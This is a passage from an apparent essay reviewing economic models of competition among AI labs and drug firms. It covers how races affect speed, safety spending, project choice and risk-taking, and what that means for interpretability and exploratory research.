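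In this model, the labs would not keep a promise to slow down. At the pace the common rule sets, any single lab would gain by speeding up again, because gaining a month is worth far more to it than the reduction in danger from waiting. If one lab kept to that pace anyway, its two rivals would cut research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the improvement from binding all three labs.

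The American government's main agreement with the labs does not limit the pace of research. On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) describes the one-page document in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

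Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it doesn't change how much each lab gains from speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs spend more on safety, though the labs would undo part of the benefit. If every lab raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, further research would be less dangerous, so waiting would reduce the danger by less, and racing labs would put the remaining 75 percent entirely into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule, it would fall to 4 percent. Writing the accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

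Full publication would slow the race even without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A lab that did more research would advance its rivals equally and would face all the extra danger itself, so its interests would match the industry's. In Gan's model, labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some private, and Gan notes that both would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish, but Gan leaves them out of the model.

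Neither remedy would necessarily help exploratory research. The common rule cuts nearly all capability research, including work on new paradigms, and publication removes the private advantage that might persuade a lab to fund such work. Both would slow the race and give interpretability researchers more time before each new level of capability, though labs might not use that time for interpretability.

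### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan chose the sensitivity of 0.075, which nobody has measured, to make labs put half their compute into research. The 7.5 percent assigned to the contest is therefore whatever discounting and shared danger do not explain. The exercise shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race like this, but it gives no independent evidence that labs race because of the prize.

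The risk figures are also judgments. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan reruns the model at 25 percent, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, instead of 91 percent. These shares also depend on which force is removed first. If labs already count all the danger their own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap in the high-risk case and 20 percent in the low-risk case. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed.

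If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the neglect of shared danger are enough to push labs past half their compute, even without a contest for first place. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, but those answers do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so they probably understate the comparable figure. In this model, a leader who thinks catastrophe unlikely could therefore race without believing in a prize for first place.

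Customers' payments during the takeoff don't count towards a lab's payoff either. This helps explain the prediction that labs without a contest would do almost no research, which is strange because companies lose customers when their models fall behind. The hurdle leaves out the reason a lab has to do research quickly when it needs to sell a better model next quarter.

For the question of exploratory research, though, the model's most serious limitation is that it fixes safety effort, so it cannot show whether belief in decisive advantage shrinks safety research. If labs could choose their safety spending, they would move the customers' share into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model.

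### When labs choose how careful to be

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the safety level it chose. Teams also vary in enmity, which is how much they mind a rival winning. At one extreme, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At the other, it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. Higher enmity means a larger gap between the prizes for winning and losing, which makes the race more dangerous.

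Whether a lab gains by lowering safety depends on both the prize gap and how much the cut raises its chance of winning. Suppose two labs each choose a safety level of 90 percent and have equal chances. One considers dropping to 80 percent, which would raise its chance of winning to 60 percent. If it values disaster at zero, it gains from the cut only when second place is worth less than a third of first. If the same cut raised its chance only to 55 percent, it would not gain even if second place were worthless.

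In the original model, the competitor with even the smallest lead in performance is certain to win, which makes it unusually tempting to cut corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assume instead that better performance only improves the odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead produces a larger chance of victory. Information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, because competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn they are close.

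Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In terms of the basic race, second place is so bad that the prize gap stays large even when first place is unattractive.

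Their model also complicates the idea that scarce compute makes labs neglect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below a critical number of firms, it may also make the outcome safer, because firms can be both fast and careful, but above that number it increases the danger. According to UChicago Harris, a credible promise by one firm to be more careful should also lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, labs respond to a competitor's small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times the business each lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. At exactly three times, the ratio Gan assumes, they do not respond.

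The risk of a shared catastrophe may not restrain a race at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the first to deploy gets almost all of the prize. If one player waits and the rival deploys, the player who waited faces the same danger without the prize. The harm from a catastrophe therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe makes players more likely to deploy at an expected loss, because it lowers the value of deployment without making them wait.

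This conflicts with Gan's finding that greater danger makes delay more valuable, because the two models differ in how much danger one lab can remove by holding back. In Gan's model the danger comes from each lab's own work, so a lab that stops removes a third of it, whereas in Tan's model a player that holds back removes none, because the rival will deploy anyway. A leader who sees the race as Tan does would have little use for warnings about catastrophe but would respond to a smaller gap between the prizes. Tan therefore proposes making the winner share the prize and imposing liability for unsafe deployment.

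All these models support the prediction that a larger prize gap can make labs less cautious, at least when caution sets them back in the race. In these models, safety work only holds a lab back, like a final round of tests that delays a release. Interpretability fits this description only in part, since a lab that understands its model's faults may also be able to build a better model. A racing lab has less reason to cut interpretability work the more that work helps it compete.

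### When rivals can hold back together

The labs in these models mostly make one choice and stick to it. Real labs watch each other and can respond, which may let them slow down without a binding rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

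Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, which means keeping level with the threshold. If it is between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing at all times does not.

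With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms would each be about 16 percent better off if both paced forever than if both raced forever. But a firm that slows down against a rival that keeps racing only loses ground. In an example with a small initial lead, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off if it slows until the rival catches up than if it races at once. So both firms may race even though they would prefer not to.

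In this model, a larger β makes restraint easier, even though it makes falling behind worse. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising β from 1 to 1.5 halves the lower cutoff, so the firms can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger. When two firms advance together, each gains only α − β, because the other's advance cancels much of its gain. A larger β shrinks what remains, so the firms give up less by agreeing to slow down.

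That result depends on a lead never becoming decisive. However far behind a firm falls, it still earns something and can keep racing, so it can punish a rival for speeding up. A leader who believes in decisive advantage expects this threat to fail once its rival is too far behind to compete. That belief could therefore undermine restraint more than a large β does. Fudenberg and Koh do not model a point after which a firm can no longer compete.

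Secrecy also weakens the threat. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the progress. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone reacts, so at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Models that labs withhold from release therefore make mutual restraint harder to sustain, even if no one outside ever uses them. Independent evaluators working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

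Firms must also trust each other to respond sensibly. In January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm may suspect its rival would never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or never. Better monitoring can at first make this worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

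## Why competition favours quick projects over slow ones

In the race models of Loury, Gan and others, a lab chooses how fast to do research but not which research to do. Real labs also choose between projects, and a lab that wants to finish sooner may drop a five-year project for a six-month one.

### Two projects and a race

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) models firms that can work on two inventions. One is slow but more valuable, like a vaccine in a pandemic, and the other is quick but less valuable, like a drug that treats the disease. The two are partial substitutes, so each is worth less once the other exists. In the paper's example, the vaccine is worth 10 and the drug 6 if neither exists yet. The vaccine's value falls to 5 once the drug exists, because people at low risk have less reason to take it, and the drug's value falls to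 3 once the vaccine exists. Society therefore gains 13 in total if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does.

Each firm has one unit of research effort, which it can split between the projects. The firm that makes the first invention collects its value, and then all the firms turn to the remaining project with equal chances of finishing it. Firms often neglect valuable research because others get much of the benefit. This model assumes that an inventor earns the invention's full value to society, so any misdirected effort must come from the race instead.

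If there are enough firms, a planner who directed them all would start with A. Many firms working together can finish either project soon, so the planner has little reason to give up value for speed. Firms that decide for themselves feel an extra pull towards B, which is the racing externality:

(N − 1)(λB × π1B − λA × π1A).

N is the number of firms, λA and λB are the discovery rates of the two projects, and π1A and π1B are what each invention earns if it comes first. The second bracket is the difference between what B and A earn per unit of time. A firm that moves to B makes it less likely that anyone will invent A first, at its full value. The firm ignores the part of this loss that falls on its rivals, which grows with the number of rivals.

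If the value of both inventions is multiplied by the same number, a fixed group of firms will still prefer the same one. But the higher value attracts new firms, and with enough of them, some firms will leave the slower, more valuable invention for the quicker one. Bryan and colleagues conclude that when a field becomes more lucrative, research in it speeds up but moves towards quicker, less valuable projects. In this model, a lab leader who comes to think that every advance in AI is worth ten times as much has no new reason to prefer quick work until more rivals arrive.

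Firms can also err in the opposite direction. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), which presents an earlier and more general model, finds that firms sometimes choose inventions that are too difficult because they can keep a larger share of the benefit. For this reason, a lab might prefer a hard new architecture to an easy improvement that rivals could copy within weeks.

### How many rivals it takes

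Bryan and colleagues give no discovery rates for their vaccine and drug, so the following calculation is illustrative and not a result from their paper. Suppose a firm's discovery rate is 0.2 a year on A and 0.4 on B, and the discount rate is 0.1. The table compares a firm's expected payoff when every firm works on A with its expected payoff when it alone switches to B. It shows this comparison first with the values of 5 and 3 for the second invention, and then with the second invention worth nothing, so that the first discovery ends the race.

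| Number of firms | Stay on A (second invention worth 5 or 3) | Switch to B (second invention worth 5 or 3) | Stay on A (second invention worthless) | Switch to B (second invention worthless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.07 | 4.95 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.71 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 1.82 | 1.85 |

A planner would start with A in every row. When the second invention keeps half its value, two firms can both work on A without either wanting to switch, but with three firms, each would gain by switching. When the second invention is worthless, firms working on A would gain by switching only once there are five of them.

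So in this example the winner-take-all race is more favourable to slow research than the milder race. In the milder race, a firm that finishes B, the quick invention, can still try for A, which is worth 5 by then, so it loses little by finishing B first, whereas in the winner-take-all race finishing B ends the firm's own chance of earning 10.

Firms can end up on B even when none would want to leave A. In the milder race with two firms, neither would want to leave B once both are working on it, although each would expect only 4.44 instead of the 5.07 it would expect if both worked on A. A firm's choice can therefore depend on what it thinks its rivals are doing. Two firms in the winner-take-all race would not get stuck on B, because either could raise its expected value from 2.67 to 2.86 by moving to A.

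Firms that believe in decisive advantage may also expect a prize for being first, such as control of the market, on top of what the inventions are worth. Suppose either invention would win this prize and the second invention is worthless. Two firms then stay on A only if the prize is below about 3.3, and four firms only if it is below about 0.3. But if only A can win the prize, a prize of 2 is enough to keep any number of firms on A, because A then earns as much per unit of time as B.

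How belief in decisive advantage affects slow research depends on which methods a lab's leaders think can win. If they expect larger versions of today's language models to secure the lead, a prize for being first gives them a strong reason to postpone all slower work. If they think only a new architecture can win, a larger prize gives them more reason to fund it, even if it takes years. Each additional rival also reduces the chance that a slow project will finish before someone else's quick one.

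### Vaccines and drugs in 2020

Bryan and colleagues tested their model on the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, using a commercial database that tracks drug companies' projects. They ended their sample in mid-June 2020 because governments had begun to subsidise vaccines heavily, which would have hidden the effect of competition. Vaccines made up 46 percent of the projects begun before March 11, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19 percent of later ones. Many of the later entrants had little experience with vaccines, but experienced firms also shifted away from them. About 76 percent of these firms' projects were vaccines before March 11 and 51 percent afterwards, though this comparison rests on only 80 projects.

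To estimate how much of the pattern came from racing, they built a version of the model in which firms enter one after another and each chooses irreversibly between a vaccine and another kind of drug. The race ends with the first success. Past approval times suggested that other drugs were about 37 percent quicker to discover than vaccines. Since many firms still chose vaccines in a crowded field, the model could match their behaviour only if a vaccine was worth about 41 times as much to its inventor as another drug. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 15.

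In the model, 81 of the 347 firms worked on vaccines. A planner who could reassign the firms but not change their number would have put 140 on vaccines. Most of the gap arose because inventors earned less than the full value of their inventions, which the calculation assumes are worth 2.7 times as much to society as to the inventor. If inventors had earned that full value, 134 firms would have chosen vaccines. Racing accounted for the remaining six firms, about 10 percent of the gap.

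This share rises to about 14 percent if a second invention keeps half its value, and to about 15 percent if discovery is 50 percent faster than past experience suggested. The share is higher for firms' other choice, between developing a new compound and repurposing an existing drug. For that choice, a planner would have had 17 percent more firms working on new compounds, and racing accounted for 34 percent of the gap.

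Firms' beliefs about their competitors had a larger effect than these shares suggest. Bryan and colleagues kept the actual entrants and the full social reward but changed the firms' expectations. If firms that entered after March 11 had expected new rivals to keep arriving at the slow early pace, 166 firms would have worked on vaccines, compared with only 108 if the earliest firms had foreseen the later rush. The most experienced vaccine developers had mostly committed before the field became crowded, so racing did less damage than it might have. Frontier labs are more like firms that foresaw the rush, because they already know they have determined rivals.

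The evidence that firms considered their rivals is indirect. When Bryan and colleagues re-estimated the model with firms that expect no competition, its mean squared error was 2.6 times as large. They also followed a programme in which experienced founders, investors and scientists advised 65 start-ups with Covid-related projects. One start-up had a new vaccine technique that a former head of a government health body considered far superior to its competitors. Advisers told the start-up that the field was too crowded, and that it should work on a broader problem or license the technique to someone further along. But the company was small and had no realistic chance of being first, and advisers might have told a leading firm something different.

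The model also greatly simplifies the pandemic. A first vaccine did not make later ones worthless, and Pfizer and BioNTech announced successful trial results in less than a year, sooner than past approval times suggested. Because of such simplifications, Bryan and colleagues advise readers to interpret the estimates cautiously. Uncaptured benefits mattered more than racing in every version of their model, but this finding depends on the rough figure of 2.7. If society valued the inventions only as much as their inventors did, a planner would have moved less than one firm to vaccines.

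### Hurrying the same project

A lab under pressure can also keep a project but spend less time on it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a model in which two scientists work in secret on the same problem. The longer a scientist works, the better the result but the greater the risk that the other publishes first. Scientists stop earlier when the gap in rewards between first and second place is larger, and when a competitor is more likely to be at work. Important problems attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most careless work on the most important problems.

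Hill and Stein tested this prediction in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the structure's importance. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared structures ranked near the top with those near the bottom. Teams finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

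Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins is of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein, and which care less about publishing first. These groups spent more time on promising structures than on less promising ones, and the quality of their work fell less as the importance of the protein rose. In a separate survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks, which suggests a smaller loss of quality than the database shows.

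Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires a better one. Interpretability research could suffer similarly if a lab stopped once it had an explanation good enough to publish but too incomplete to reveal a model's faults.

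Firms also sacrifice quality for speed when the pressure comes from a deadline rather than a rival. In *Need for Speed*, Caicedo and Pearce (2024) studied a change in American law that gave firms a reason to file patents before June 8, 1995. Inventors at the most affected firms worked 18 percent faster, and the quality of their inventions fell by 8 percent.

Researchers may hurry more than the real rewards justify. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same protein structure before either had published it. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected a loss of 59 percent. The biologists also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. AI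 lab leaders have far fewer past races to learn from, and could easily overestimate the risks and consequences of losing in the same way.

In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found that two thirds of applicants who lost a patent race still received a patent, though a narrower one. They identified races by looking for pairs of American patent applications in which an examiner rejected claims in one because the other, filed up to 18 months earlier and still secret, already covered them. About a tenth of patents were in such races, ranging from 4.9 percent in biotechnology to 15.7 percent in computing.

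Firms that won patent races did 14 percent more follow-on research on the invention than firms that lost, and Thompson and Kuhn consider this a lower bound because they could not observe many abandoned applications. But the largest companies won and lost about equally often, and winning a single race made no detectable difference to a company's profits or research spending. In this record, a head start on one invention rarely grows into a lead for the whole company. However, Thompson and Kuhn's method misses races in which one side gave up early, and those may be the races with the most decisive leads.

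### Crowding into promising areas

Competition does not always draw researchers towards small, easy inventions. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model a fixed number of researchers choosing among many open problems, and find that too many work on the "hot" ones, which offer the highest expected return per researcher. The hot problems are the most valuable ones if all problems are equally difficult, and the easiest ones if all are equally valuable.

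Their smallest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher working alone on a problem has a 3 in 8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1 in 2 chance. Over two periods, the total expected value is about 2.55 if the researchers start on different problems and 2.50 if both start on the more valuable one. But if one researcher is already working on the more valuable problem, the other can expect 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the other problem. Joining is attractive partly because the newcomer takes a third of the first researcher's chance of success, while the chance that either succeeds rises only from 3 in 8 to 1 in 2.

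Researchers also hurry to solve valuable problems because they expect somebody else to solve any they leave for later. A planner would take into account that a problem left open today can still be solved tomorrow. In one version of the model, in which researchers never change problems, a planner could raise the total value of research by up to about 20 percent.

This is compatible with Bryan and colleagues' model, even though their firms abandon the valuable project, because researchers in both models are drawn to whatever earns most per unit of time and ignore how their choice harms others. In the vaccine example, the drug earns more (0.4 × 6 = 2.4 a year, against 0.2 × 10 = 2). The loss in Bryan and colleagues' model comes from firms lowering the value of a slow project by finishing a substitute, while in Hopenhayn and Squintani's it comes from researchers duplicating one another's work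 and using up the best problems too early.

Scaling up language models has offered a high and fairly predictable return, so crowding could explain why the major labs all work on the same technology, which Tworek complained about. This explanation doesn't require belief in decisive advantage, because Hopenhayn and Squintani's result is the same whether the first to solve a problem takes all the value or all the researchers working on it share the value equally. Crowding can also help a new paradigm once it starts to look promising, because the labs that ignored it would then all rush in, though the next idea would remain neglected in the meantime.

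Projects in both models differ in speed and value but not in how widely their results vary, so we can learn little about risk from them. Kwon (2010), in *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure*, separates risky research from basic research, which seeks general understanding and is usually far from any product. Kwon finds that firms competing for several patents at once do too little of both, even if nobody can imitate their inventions. As competition increases, they do relatively less basic research but more risky research. Competition could therefore lead a lab to cut a long-term programme to understand neural networks while funding more high-risk projects.

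### Paying for slow work

Racing distorts firms' choices even when inventors earn the full value of their inventions, so raising rewards alone doesn't correct the distortion. Bryan and colleagues warn that subsidising all research in a field makes the distortion worse by attracting more firms. The same applies to patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for a patent and makes the invention freely available. Bryan and Lemus explain that patents and prizes in general may fail because whether a firm chose the right invention depends on what it could have invented instead, and these rewards don't take that into account.

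Bryan and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy an invention that does not exist yet. To help slow projects, the buyer must promise to pay what the invention was worth before any substitute existed, even if a substitute arrives first. A firm working on a vaccine then stands to lose less if another firm quickly develops a drug. The second is a targeted subsidy, which pays firms to start difficult, valuable projects but not quicker ones. The third is to let rivals form joint research ventures for hard projects and to exempt these from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Partners who share the result have no reason to race each other. In April 2020 the drug companies Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline, normally rivals, agreed to develop a Covid-19 vaccine together.

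In the Covid-19 model, subsidies would have been much cheaper than purchase commitments. Paying every firm that started on a vaccine about 30 percent of the value of an ordinary drug would have brought the number of firms close to the planner's 140, at a total cost of about 43 times that value. A commitment to buy only a vaccine would have needed to pay 2.85 times what the vaccine would otherwise have earned its inventor, or about 116 times the value of an ordinary drug. Most of that money would have made up for benefits that the inventor could not capture. If the vaccine had been worth no more to society than to its inventor, a subsidy of 0.3 percent would have been enough to correct for racing.

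Joint ventures can reduce the variety of research, which is a drawback if nobody knows which approach will work. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that merging firms duplicate less of each other's work but also develop fewer kinds of project. A joint venture between AI labs could have the same effect if it made them agree on a single approach to interpretability.

Making inventions more expensive to release might also help. In Llambias and Murphy's *Research Races* (2026), two firms can work on small improvements or on a radical innovation that takes two breakthroughs. If patenting and launching a product cost little, a firm that makes the first breakthrough releases it before its rival can. This shows the rival how to continue, and if the final stage is not very profitable, both firms may stop there. Higher fees or research subsidies encourage firms to delay release until the innovation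 is complete. Llambias and Murphy count clinical trials among the costs of release, so compulsory tests of new AI models might have a similar effect. But labs would then keep their progress secret for longer, which makes it harder for rivals to restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

These remedies would be easiest to apply to AI where outsiders can tell whether a project has succeeded. A government could promise to buy an interpretability method that finds hidden faults in a frontier model, at a price that would not fall if cheaper tests of the model's output appeared first. A vaccine can be tested in a clinical trial, but researchers have no equally accepted way to check whether an explanation of a whole model is correct. A subsidy avoids this problem because it pays for work rather than results, but someone still has to choose which work to subsidise, and labs would have an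 incentive to relabel ordinary research as work that qualifies.

### How AI labs differ from drug companies

The pandemic attracted hundreds of firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The racing externality grows with the number of rivals, so it should be weaker among these companies unless quick projects earn much more per unit of time than slow ones. The cost of chips also keeps most newcomers out, so a larger prize may not attract the extra rivals that cause the shift to quick projects in Bryan and colleagues' model.

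Quick AI projects can also make slow ones easier. A better language model can write code for experiments with new architectures, and its customers help pay for those experiments, whereas a drug does little to help anyone invent a vaccine. If the vaccine and the drug in the worked example kept their full values whichever came first, even a planner would start with the drug, because it earns more per unit of time. A lab that improves its current models first may therefore be choosing a sensible order. But a strong language model also lowers the reward for a new architecture that would do the same jobs only slightly better, just as the drug lowers the reward for the vaccine.

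Another difference is that a firm in these models gets no closer to success by working longer. After four years on project A, its chance of success in the next month is the same as a newcomer's. Slow research in AI often accumulates, as tools and partial explanations make the next step easier. A lab that has nearly finished such research therefore has more reason to continue than the models imply. A lab that has not started has less reason to begin, because it would be far behind any rival that already had.

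Interpretability fits the two-project model worst because it is rarely a rival route to the same prize. A lab does not usually win customers or a lasting lead by explaining its model, and the work has no clear finish. Hill and Stein's scientists, who cut short work that would have been better with more time, are a closer comparison. Much of the benefit of published interpretability research also goes to rivals and the public. According to the pandemic estimates, drug companies' inability to capture the benefits of vaccines deterred far more of them than racing did. If AI labs are similar, persuading their leaders that no lead will last would restore only a small part of the missing research.

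## When a race rewards risky and unusual research

A race favours quick projects over slow ones, but research can be risky without being slow. If only the best result earns anything, a failed project leaves a lab no worse off than a mediocre success, and an exceptional result could win the whole prize. On this reasoning, a lab that believes in decisive advantage should fund more long shots.

Economists have argued since 1980 about whether a race rewards risky and unusual research. Their models suggest that the case for such research is strongest for labs that are behind or have many rivals, and that it can fail for a lab level with one strong rival.

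### When only the best result counts

Dasgupta and Maskin model two firms whose projects produce inventions of uncertain quality. Society uses only the better invention, and the firm that made it earns its full value. In their example, one firm's project yields a quality between 4 and 5, with all values equally likely. The other firm can choose the same kind of project or a more variable one, with a quality between 3 and 6.

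Both projects have an average quality of 4.5 and a one-half chance of winning. But a firm with the variable project tends to win with a better invention, which raises its expected earnings from 2.33 to 2.61. Its rival's expected earnings fall from 2.33 to 2.28, because the rival now sometimes loses with an excellent result and sometimes wins with a poor one, which is worth less.

Society also gains from the variable project, because the better of the two inventions improves from 4.67 to 4.89 on average. That gain of 0.22 is smaller than the firm's gain of 0.28. If the variable project costs an extra 0.25, the firm will choose it anyway, and society will lose slightly. Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion that competing firms take too much risk therefore means that firms will pay more for risk than it is worth to society, not that risky research is bad for society.

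The proof requires that very good results not be too rare. The likelihood of a given quality must fall by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in quality. Exploratory research may not meet this condition, since small improvements are common and breakthroughs are rare. If it doesn't, firms might take too much risk or too little.

Dasgupta and Maskin assume here that the winner takes everything, so this part of their analysis doesn't show how a growing prize gap affects risk-taking. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) divides a fixed total prize by rank and lets competitors choose any distribution of results, at a cost. For a broad class of costs, a more unequal division makes results both better on average and riskier.

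In a simple model, three labs compete for prizes totaling 100, and each unit of performance costs a lab 1. If first place earns 67 and second place 33, each lab's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 67. If first place earns all 100, the average result stays at 33, but the median falls from 33 to 25 and the top tenth of results starts at 81 instead of 60. The low results come from labs that barely tried rather than from failed experiments, so a wider spread of results is not always a sign of exploration.

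The model in *Search Contests* (2026) is closer to what happens in a research lab. Competitors pay to draw one result after another and submit one when it is good enough. A higher prize makes them more selective, so they submit better results but spend more to find them. The prize that is best for society doesn't depend on the average quality of the results, but it rises when exceptional results become more likely. If a lab can test each idea in days, a larger prize could lead it to test more of them. If each test takes months, being selective takes time that the lab's rivals can use.

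### Why the shape of the gamble matters

Suppose a rival is certain to reach some decisive capability in year 4. A lab that is level with the rival can also reach it in year 4 and have an even chance of winning the tie, or it can choose one of three riskier projects that take four years on average. The table shows the lab's chance of winning with each project and the average date of the first success by either lab, ignoring discounting.

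| Project | When the lab finishes | Chance of beating the rival | Average date of first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Year 4 for certain | 50% (tie) | 4.0 |
| Even gamble | Year 2 (50%) or year 6 (50%) | 50% | 3.0 |
| Usually early | Year 3.5 (80%) or year 6 (20%) | 80% | 3.6 |
| Long shot | Year 2 (25%) or year 4.67 (75%) | 25% | 3.5 |

If the prize is the same whenever the lab wins it, the lab cares only about finishing before year 4. It will choose the project that usually finishes half a year early, even though that project helps society least of the risky ones. The long shot would halve the lab's chance of winning, because it usually finishes slightly late. Its small chance of finishing two years early doesn't make up for this, since that is no better for the lab than finishing six months early.

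A new architecture resembles the long shot, because it will probably disappoint but could produce a large advance. Well-tested improvements to an existing model more closely resemble the project that is usually early. In this example, a lab that is level in the race would therefore avoid the new architecture, and a larger prize would increase the loss from choosing it.

Skewness, or how lopsided the finishing dates are, helps explain why economists reached different conclusions. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz argued that competition may make firms research too fast and take too little risk. Klette and de Meza disagreed in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (1986), finding that when finishing dates vary symmetrically, as in the even gamble, competing firms cannot choose less risk than is best for society and may choose more.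 In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), Bhattacharya and Mookherjee concluded that the difference between what firms choose and what is best for society depends on skewness and on how much people dislike risk.

All three positions make sense if an earlier discovery is also worth more to the winner. Suppose the prize starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each year of delay. Compared with the safe project, the even gamble is worth 1 more to both the lab and society, so their interests agree. The project that is usually early is worth 2.2 more to the lab but only 0.4 more to society, so the lab is too eager to take that risk. The long shot is worth 1 less to the lab but 0.5 more to society, so the lab is too cautious.

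Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, also finds that competing firms take too little risk, but for a different reason. In Cabral's model, research benefits society more than it benefits the firm, and the size of this gap varies. An inventor might, for example, capture most of the value of a modest improvement but little of the value of a breakthrough that transforms many industries. Firms would then undervalue projects that might lead to breakthroughs. Dasgupta and Maskin exclude this possibility by assuming that the winner earns the invention's full value.

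These papers mostly compare firms' choices with what is best for society. Whether believing in decisive advantage makes a lab explore less is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the lab gives up to explore. A lab rarely has to stake everything on one project. In Gan's model, each of three evenly matched labs has about a one in three chance of winning, and gaining or losing a month changes that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. Suppose testing a new architecture would delay a lab's main project by a month, but success would guarantee victory. The test improves the lab's odds of winning if its chance of success is above about 2.5 percent. If success would give the lab only a one-year lead, that chance must be above about 7 percent.

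The size of the prize does not affect these thresholds, because the delay and the breakthrough both change the lab's chance of winning the same prize. Contest sensitivity does affect them, and if each month counts for twice as much, the first threshold rises from 2.5 to about 5 percent. A lab leader therefore has a new reason to cancel the test after becoming convinced that tiny leads decide the contest, but not after becoming convinced that the prize is enormous.

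### More rivals make variance more valuable

March found that variable results help an organisation come first more as the number of competitors grows. If results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the organisation has one rival, only average performance affects its chance of coming first. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the average becomes irrelevant.

Dasgupta and Maskin's example shows the same pattern. Suppose every rival's result falls between 4 and 5. The next table shows a lab's chance of coming first if its result falls in that same range, if it falls between 3 and 6, and if it varies just as widely as in the second case but is half a point worse on average.

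| Number of rivals | Same as rivals | More variable, same average | More variable, lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
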